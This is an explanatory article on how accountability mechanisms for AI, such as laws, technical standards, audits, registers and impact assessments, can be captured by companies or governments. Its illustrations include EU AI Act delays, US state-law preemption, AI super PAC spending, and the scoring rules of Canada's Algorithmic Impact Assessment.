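# Accountability mechanisms for AI and their capture by state or commercial power

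## What accountability for AI is, and what counts as capture

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, price loans and select welfare claims for investigation. Accountability for AI is the set of arrangements that oblige the people behind such systems to answer for what the systems do. These arrangements include laws, courts, audits, public reports, human reviewers, company boards, whistleblowers and regulators. Each gives somebody some power over a company or government office, so the company or office has a reason to want control of it. Gaining and keeping that control is usually called capture.

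People use both "accountability" and "capture" loosely. Lechterman (2021) observed in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that some writers on AI treat accountability as almost the same as being morally justifiable, while others mean only a check that an algorithm complies with existing law. People often use "capture" for any regulation that turned out badly.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

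A stricter definition comes from the study of public administration. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which set out to assess whether European Union institutions were accountable, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor informs the forum about its conduct and, particularly after a failure, gives reasons for it. The forum then asks questions and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

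The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a report on its software has been transparent, but no particular body has to read the report or can demand a better one. A public consultation before a launch is participation, because nobody is yet explaining past conduct to someone who will judge it. Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires a possible penalty. Bovens holds that it does, though the penalty need not be imposed. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Ruinous publicity also counts as a consequence. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same model to AI and argues more strictly that there is no accountability without a sanction, because a powerful actor can otherwise decline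 to take part.

Suppose a woman applies for a job in a warehouse. Software scores her application at 58 out of 100, the recruiter opens only applications above 70, and she receives a form rejection letter. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that put the software to use. The firm that built the software is the developer. The developer's suppliers may include one firm that sold it old hiring records to train on and another that licensed it a general-purpose language model. At the employer, a manager bought the product and chose 70 as the cut-off, and the recruiter never looked below it. All of these people and organisations are possible actors.

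The possible forums are as numerous. Bovens listed five kinds for public bodies, and each has a counterpart here:

- political forums, such as lawmakers who can call the companies to a hearing, and the press;
- legal forums, meaning a court that hears a discrimination claim;
- administrative forums, such as an equality regulator or an outside auditor;
- professional forums, such as an association of recruiters with a disciplinary code;
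- social forums, such as a trade union or a group that campaigns for jobseekers.

Forums can also be private. The recruiter answers to the manager, the manager to the directors, and the developer to the employer, which can cancel the contract. The applicant becomes a forum only if some rule lets her demand reasons and contest the score.

Lechterman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron between agent accountability, which a person owes to whoever delegated a task to them, and forensic accountability, which concerns responsibility for a wrong under general moral or legal standards. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers very well to the governments that authorise it but very poorly to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics are arguing about different kinds of accountability. The same can be true of hiring software. The developer may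 send the employer detailed performance figures every week and fix every fault the employer reports without helping the applicant with 58 points.

### A standard to judge by, and somebody to answer

A forum also needs a standard to judge against. Suppose the software rejects women more often than men but predicts fairly well who will still be in the job after a year. It fails if the standard is equal selection rates but passes if the standard is accurate prediction. If nobody has chosen the standard in advance, the developer can report whichever figure makes the product look better, and the forum has no grounds to object. Lechterman concludes that the main job of accountability is to verify compliance with principles "once those principles are settled", and that no theory of accountability can supply those principles. But Lechterman adds that people who disagree about fairness can still recognise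 gross wrongdoing, and that making companies give accounts of themselves can help lawmakers work out what the standard should be.

It can also be unclear who has to answer. The employer can say that it did not build the software and cannot see how it produces a score. The developer can say that it sold a ranking tool, and that the employer chose the cut-off and made the decision. If the fault lies in the training records, the developer can blame the supplier, which can say that it never knew what the records were for. All of these claims may be true. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it inside a public organisation: hold the organisation itself to account, hold the person at the top, hold any member for the whole, or hold each person for their own share. The first is the easiest to use, because the forum does not have to find out which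 official did what. It works less well when the people involved work for three separate companies under three contracts.

One solution is to assign accountability without establishing who was at fault. According to Lechterman, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that someone can be accountable for a harm they weren't responsible for, such as harm done by a subordinate, a pet or a machine. A law can therefore make the employer accountable to the applicant, and leave the employer to recover its losses from the developer.

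### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture begins with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, and an industry with enough political weight will try to use that power to keep out rivals, fix prices, hamper substitutes or obtain subsidies. Stigler's best example is the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds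 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, roads were better, and rail journeys were long enough for lorries to pose little threat.

The weakness lies in the method. Stigler worked backwards from effects to purposes: find out who gained, and infer that the rule existed for their sake. But every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, made this complaint and proposed a more demanding definition. Regulation is captured, on their account, when an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Someone who alleges capture should show three things:

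1. a stated account of the public interest, open to refutation;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations of capture meet that standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to fight the new federal railway commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Writers have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938, does not quite meet their standard, because evidence on the third point is still hard to find.

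Carpenter and Moss draw two distinctions that are useful for AI. First, capture comes in degrees. When it is weak, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should, and abolishing the rule would make things worse. Second, capture can involve weakening a rule as well as obtaining one. They call this weakening corrosive capture, and think it has been the main source of alarm in recent decades.

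An industry may also capture its regulator without bribes, threats or job offers. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as their own kind (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know socially (relationships). Part of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers named some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money when dividing a sum. The rest of the evidence is closer to anecdote. When staff of a new American consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the bank's regulator.

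Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to prove. As Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, a regulator's decision always has more than enough causes to explain it. An official who sincerely believes in free markets will make the same decisions as one whose friends are bankers. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea only where firms deliberately try to shape what regulators think. That limit seems right, since otherwise every change in prevailing ideas would count as capture by whoever gained from it.

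Oversight of AI seems prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of them present in AI: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows far more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the companies that have it for help.

### Capture by the state

The three tests do not require the party responsible for capture to be a company. Carpenter and Moss say that "interest" could replace "industry" in their definition, and have trade unions in mind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and teachers, which might sway an AI regulator as much as AI firms could. Stigler also acknowledged in passing that an industry could be "singled out by the state to be used for alien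 purposes".

The definition extends easily to governments and to forums other than regulators. An accountability mechanism is captured when a powerful party's own actions lastingly divert it from the interests of the people an AI system affects to the interests of that party. The capture is commercial if the party builds, sells or uses AI for profit, and it is capture by the state if the party holds government power. Suppose the warehouse belongs to a ministry, and the equality regulator finds that the software marks down applicants from districts that vote for the opposition. The minister replaces the head of the regulator, and the new head closes this case and others like it. Or suppose that officials with the power to delay an AI product on safety grounds repeatedly hint to its maker that approval will come sooner if the product stops criticising the president. The older term "state capture"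 refers to nearly the reverse, in which private interests gain control of a government.

Capture by the state is harder to define than commercial capture, because elected governments are supposed to direct public bodies. Bovens describes two perspectives on accountability that can lead to different judgments here. From a democratic perspective, accountability is good when it lets voters and their representatives control officials. From a constitutional perspective, it is good when it stops those in office from abusing power, which requires courts and auditors that a majority cannot simply overrule. It is capture when a minister gets the regulator to ignore the hiring law, but not when the minister persuades parliament in open debate to change it. An intermediate case is a governing party that lawfully votes to exempt its own systems from review, which may be acceptable from the democratic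 perspective but is wrong from the constitutional one.

### Failures that resemble capture

An accountability mechanism can fail the people affected by AI for reasons other than capture, and those failures need different remedies. The hard cases come from financial and environmental regulation, where the debate about capture is older.

When a regulator does little, people often first suspect a lack of money, but the way a regulator is funded can also be a means of capture. The American Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could to some extent choose their regulator by choosing their legal form. According to Kwak, the agency seems to have courted fee-paying banks by promising lax supervision, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was. Underfunding by a legislature is not in itself capture,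 but an agency whose income depends on pleasing the firms it oversees is on the way to it. If those firms fought for the arrangement or exploited it, the case may also meet the third test.

Incompetence can look like capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators called the offshore drilling regulator a rubber stamp for BP, and reports emerged that its staff had partied with industry managers. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible here, but they compare the evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him. An agency that failed to understand the risk of a blowout would have approved the same wells.

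The third case concerns legitimate influence. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, applied. Twenty-five states backed Smiley and fifteen backed the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak, who is critical of the policy, allows that the regulator might have been reading the statute honestly and that sparing banks fifty sets of rules might have made credit cheaper, even though the outcome looks like a favour to the industry. Lobbying can even improve a rule. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* shows in a formal model that an industry can supply more of the information good rules need when it has a chance of winning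 the regulator over, so complete immunity from influence is not generally the best design. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats industry participation in AI policy as both important and a route to capture.

### Whose public interest?

Judging the Smiley case requires deciding what was good for the public, which is disputed, and the first of the three tests has the same problem. Carpenter and Moss don't say whether to measure the public good by the settled will of democratic majorities or by an economist's calculation of welfare. They ask only that the accuser state a measure and defend it. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one practical measure, the purposes written into statutes that have survived challenge in court. This works for an agency that strays from its mandate, but it cannot detect capture that took place in the legislature, so it would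 miss most of Stigler's lorry limits, which were set by statute.

With AI there is often no statute to consult. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that governments and AI companies both claim to serve the public interest but disagree on what it requires. Polling users does not settle the question, because a majority may not notice a harm that falls on a minority. Citizens' panels run by companies are also flawed, because the company chooses the questions and may ignore the answers. Cohen and Suzor conclude that the public interest has to stay open to challenge, and that challengers need the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. This does not end the dispute, but it gives a reason to worry most about arrangements in which the powerful party alone says what the public interest is, since nobody is then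 in a position to show that the party is wrong.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Bovens's stages and the need for a standard lead to four questions. These are close to the political scientist Johan Olsen's description of accountability, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, as a matter of establishing facts, applying standards and building the capacity to sanction. In the hiring example, each question marks a point where a company or a government could take control.

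| Question | How a company could take hold | How a government could take hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The developer picks the fairness measure its product passes | Officials exempt their own hiring software |
| Who controls the evidence? | The employer decides which records the auditor sees | A ministry declares the records secret |
| Who judges? | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | A minister appoints a loyal regulator |
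| Who can impose a consequence? | Only the employer can act, by ending a contract it likes | Prosecutors answer to the minister whose office is at fault |

A bad answer to one of these questions shows where capture could happen, but proving that it did happen still requires the three tests. Accountability also requires good answers to all four questions. An independent regulator with a clear standard and the power to fine can do nothing about a score if it never sees the records behind it. For AI, evidence is often the hardest of the four to secure because, as Kun points out, the forum usually depends on the actor's cooperation for any detailed information, and even specialists cannot fully explain how many of the systems work.

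## How companies influence AI laws and technical standards

Companies take part in every stage of making a rule about AI, usually lawfully. Officials and lawmakers decide which problem needs a rule, someone drafts a text, and others amend it. The most important words in the finished law are often vague, so regulators or technical committees work out what they mean in practice. Governments then set a date for the rule to take effect, and sometimes move it.

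The developer of the warehouse's hiring software benefits most if lawmakers worry about something else, such as fake videos, and never regulate recruitment. If they do regulate it, the developer can ask them to define "high-risk" software as software that rejects people with no human involved, which would exclude a product that only ranks applicants. If the law demands "appropriate" accuracy, the developer can send its engineers to the committee that decides how accurate is appropriate. It can also ask for another two years to prepare. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly urged European regulators in a white paper to read the high-risk category narrowly for general-purpose systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives this white paper as an example of possible capture.

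### What policy experts described

Companies mostly influence AI policy in private, so Wei and colleagues asked people who see it happen. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Thirteen interviews were with people in American government, research or civil society, and four were with people at European and British policy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

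| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training while publicising its best uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials echoing technology executives they admire |

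Influence through the media also came up in seven interviews. Interviewees called donations and gifts important in only four, though that was two years before the election spending described below.

Companies can set the agenda in subtle ways. A company that publishes its own safety policy gives lawmakers a ready-made model for a law, one the company already follows. Companies can also steer a discussion into engineering detail. One interviewee who had worked in Congress compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing." Groups that represent patients or tenants may have a lot to say about whether a hospital or landlord should use a system, but much less about how to benchmark it.

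Wei and colleagues also collected figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. In Brussels, companies accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. Some of the lobbyists had recently been officials. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves from government to industry matter in general.

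All of this is evidence of access and effort. The counts record how many interviewees thought a channel important after being shown a list, and they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured. They feared weak regulation or none at all, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Stigler's original worry, that big firms would use regulation to keep out rivals, came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One economist thought it irrelevant to AI because a single training run can cost a billion dollars, which keeps small rivals out anyway.

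### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Pairs of researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the articles. Almost half the articles also contained an argument that seemed to excuse the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

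The totals depend heavily on judgement. When the two readers of each article first compared their choices, they had picked identical mechanisms for only 21 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism for 44 and on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable method, but different readers might well have produced a different final list.

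The choice of articles matters even more. Twenty-five came from a pool that the researchers had assembled for its coverage of capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the Reuters reports, while the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Reuters may miss lobbying that specialist reporters find. Even so, the study doesn't show that 89% of AI news involves capture, and Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

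Their list is also broader than the definition in the previous section. It includes ignoring copyright or privacy law, but a company can break a law without capturing anyone. It also includes officials who repeat an industry's arguments, though some may do so because they agree with them. The list is most useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

### What companies put in writing

Public comments on proposed rules are one channel of influence open enough to examine directly. An American federal agency that plans a rule generally has to publish the proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Some fear that companies use this stage to swamp officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 substantial comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information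 on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

Tran and colleagues found that, among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Companies did not cite their own research unusually often, but when they did, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues conclude that their findings offer little support for the view that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through the information they supply.

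Trade associations, which mostly speak for companies, complicate the finding. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the legal argument to their associations. A comment with few citations can also still persuade, particularly if its author has met privately with the official. The study covers what people sent to agencies but not what the agencies did with it. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by the political scientist Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

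### Europe's technical standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It sets out broad duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices, and leaves much of the detail to "harmonised standards". The process has four steps:

1. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. Experts on a joint committee draft it.
3. National standards organisations, which are the members of CEN and CENELEC, comment and vote.
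4. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal.

Regulators must then presume that a system built to the committee's standard complies with the matching parts of the law. The unelected committee therefore has a large say in what the law requires.

National bodies nominate the experts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer for several years. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that just over half of the committee's 143 members came from companies and consultancies. That balance is worrying, but it does not show whose wording was adopted, and standards also need the technical knowledge of people who build AI systems.

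Work on the AI Act's harmonised standards has run very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still preparing the rest. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing AI standards bodies down. If so, this would be an effective form of capture, because late standards became a reason to postpone the law. But this is one anonymous suspicion from early 2024, and volunteer committees writing standards for a new technology can be slow even when nobody is trying to delay them.

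### The code of practice

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and instead points developers to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and a final version in July 2025. A developer that follows the code does not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

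Birhane and colleagues, citing three critics of the code, write that it grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Consistent with this criticism, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider.

To show capture, Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of a public interest, a shift away from it, and company action that helped cause the shift. The Act includes protecting fundamental rights among its aims, which gives one measure of the public interest, and the change in the third draft moved away from that aim. The evidence that companies helped cause the change is much weaker. They took part in the drafting and had an obvious interest in a shorter list of duties, but the drafters could have had their own reasons. They may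 have thought that other parts of the Act dealt with discrimination better, because whether a model discriminates depends a good deal on how a deployer uses it. Settling the question would require comparing the companies' comments with the drafters' reasons for each change.

### The Digital Omnibus

In mid-2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main effect was on dates.

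| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New bans on certain harmful uses | None | 2 December 2026 |

As of December 2026, only part of the Act applies. Its original bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, regulators have been able to enforce the rules that apply. A job applicant rejected by hiring software today cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules, which will take effect 16 months later than lawmakers originally promised.

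The delay shows some signs of capture. Companies had campaigned for it, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically took up the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems plainly gained. But the EU also had a reason that did not depend on lobbying, because without standards companies would have had to obey rules whose practical meaning was unsettled.

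Not every change in the Omnibus favoured industry. Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that it tightened restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Some critics think companies got too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave companies more time. If industry had been in full control, it would presumably have had the duties themselves rewritten. Weak capture remains possible, since 16 months without rules is worth money to the companies concerned. The evidence so far shows that companies campaigned and benefited, but there is also a plausible alternative explanation.

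### Overriding American state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. Many companies would prefer a single national rule, and Congress can impose one through "preemption", in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years through a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The vote is some evidence that the industry had not captured Congress by then.

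The effort moved to the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

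Congress tried again in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the draft offered audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

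The same two members later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and protect children. In November Trahan proposed turning the override into a "floor", so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

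Complying with fifty different state laws is expensive, and the cost may fall hardest on small firms, so a company's support for a single national rule does not prove capture. A federal rule that offered equal protection with less paperwork would benefit both companies and the public, whereas a ban on state rules with no replacement would mainly benefit companies. A federal floor, which sets minimum protections and lets states exceed them, would make the second outcome much less likely, though someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective".

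Colorado comes closest to meeting the requirements for capture. Its 2024 law stated a public interest, which was to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with one based on giving people notice. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. There was also deliberate company action, since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to stop the original law. But the Justice Department had also sued, no court had ruled on either case, and Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he signed it. Any of these might explain the retreat. If the federal lawsuit was decisive, the pressure came from a government as well as a company, and separating the two would require evidence about who asked for that lawsuit.

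### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence AI laws by spending on elections. AI money entered the 2026 congressional elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has substantial backing from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

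AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter went to one New York primary, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

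The donors did worse in the general election. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, Darline Graham, whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the donation mattered. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

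The committees were largely open about their aims, so their intent is easy to show, but it is difficult to find a policy that their money changed. The two networks also worked against each other, although both were funded by AI companies or their investors. A developer that favours regulation may favour the kind that suits its own business.

Campaign spending may also influence lawmakers in ways that election results don't show. Sledge describes a strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a group amasses a huge fund to punish candidates who oppose the regulations it wants. A lawmaker who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and super PACs on both sides also spent money in state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in August in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

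Voters also need to know who funds AI super PACs. One of them, Leading the Future, passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by Sledge reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### What the companies reply

Companies and their defenders have good answers to some of these criticisms, including that regulators cannot write sensible rules without them. Wei and colleagues accept this up to a point. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, supports it in a policy brief, noting that private firms pay more than regulators can and that some risks may be visible only to people who work close to the most advanced systems. But Mila also warns against letting companies become the sole judges of what regulators know, and finds a drawback in each usual remedy. For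 example, borrowing staff from industry builds expertise but creates a revolving door between regulators and companies. The need for expertise justifies asking companies for facts, but not letting them decide how much risk the public should accept.

Companies also point out that some of them have asked for regulation. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that some firms sincerely put public safety first. Others thought that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors bear the same costs, or may back a privacy rule because a rival is in trouble over privacy. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A request for regulation therefore proves little until one can compare the rule the company wants with what it already does.

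A third reply is that some rules cost a lot and protect nobody, so weakening them serves the public. Raposo makes roughly this case against the AI Act's high-risk duties, and a few writers go further, treating the danger of capture as a reason to regulate less. The argument is worth considering, because a rule that forces a small developer to produce hundreds of pages that no one reads does not protect the people it was meant to. But the argument is hard to test at present. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado repealed its original law before it took effect, so nobody has been able to measure the costs of either or whom it would have protected.

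## Public registers, impact assessments and incident reports

A regulator can enforce a rule about AI only if it knows which systems exist and what they have done. It usually learns this from one of three documents. A public register lists systems in use. An impact assessment, written before anyone uses a system, describes whom it may harm and how the organisation responsible for it will limit the harm. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. The responsible organisation usually writes all three, so it decides much of what the regulator learns.

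| Document | Usual author | Usual readers | What the author can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The agency using the system, or its developer | The public, except for closed entries | A tool the author does not think of as AI |
| Impact assessment | The organisation about to use the system | A regulator, sometimes the public | A risk nobody looked into |
| Incident report | The developer | A government office | An incident the developer missed or thought too minor |

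China also has a register of algorithms, though it serves mainly to give the government control over companies.

### New York City's list of its own tools

New York City publishes a yearly report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use, under Local Law 35. New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, who audits public bodies, examined the city's oversight of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. He found that the city still relies on agencies to report their own tools and has no complete inventory of them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, and had yet to write requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

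The 2023 audit shows how an AI tool can go unreported without anyone lying. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. But it let the inspectors who check the facades of tall buildings use AI to find defects, and The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that they did not have to tell the department. New York State has a similar problem with its own agencies. Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies publicly reported using AI in ways that could directly affect the public. The others may not use such AI, or they may have read the state's guidelines differently.

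The city replied that its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. A 2025 law also requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work.

Agencies have a motive to leave tools off the list, since doing so avoids awkward questions about them. But the gaps DiNapoli found are not evidence of deliberate concealment, because confusion over what counts as AI would produce the same gaps.

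### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate an administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The requirement has applied since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A department fills in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and publishes the second result.

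The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning steps that reduce the risk. It works as follows:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score, which can reach 169. Questions about data (up to 55 points) and about effects on people and the environment (up to 52) count most.
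2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions, which can reach 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, subtract 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169 and find the level that matches the percentage.

The level determines which duties apply under the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

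| Level | Score | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | No expert review; the system may decide alone |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Expert review; the system may decide alone |
| III: high | 51–75% | Expert review; a person makes the final decision |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | More extensive expert review; a person makes the final decision |

Suppose a department plans to automate decisions on a housing benefit. Its answers give a raw score of 90 and a mitigation score of 60. The mitigation score is 78% of the maximum, so there is no deduction. The current score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts the system at Level III, and a person must make every final decision.

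An official then revises two mitigation answers, each worth one point, which raises the mitigation score to 62 and triggers the 15% deduction. The current score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The software may now decide claims alone, although neither the algorithm nor its effect on claimants has changed.

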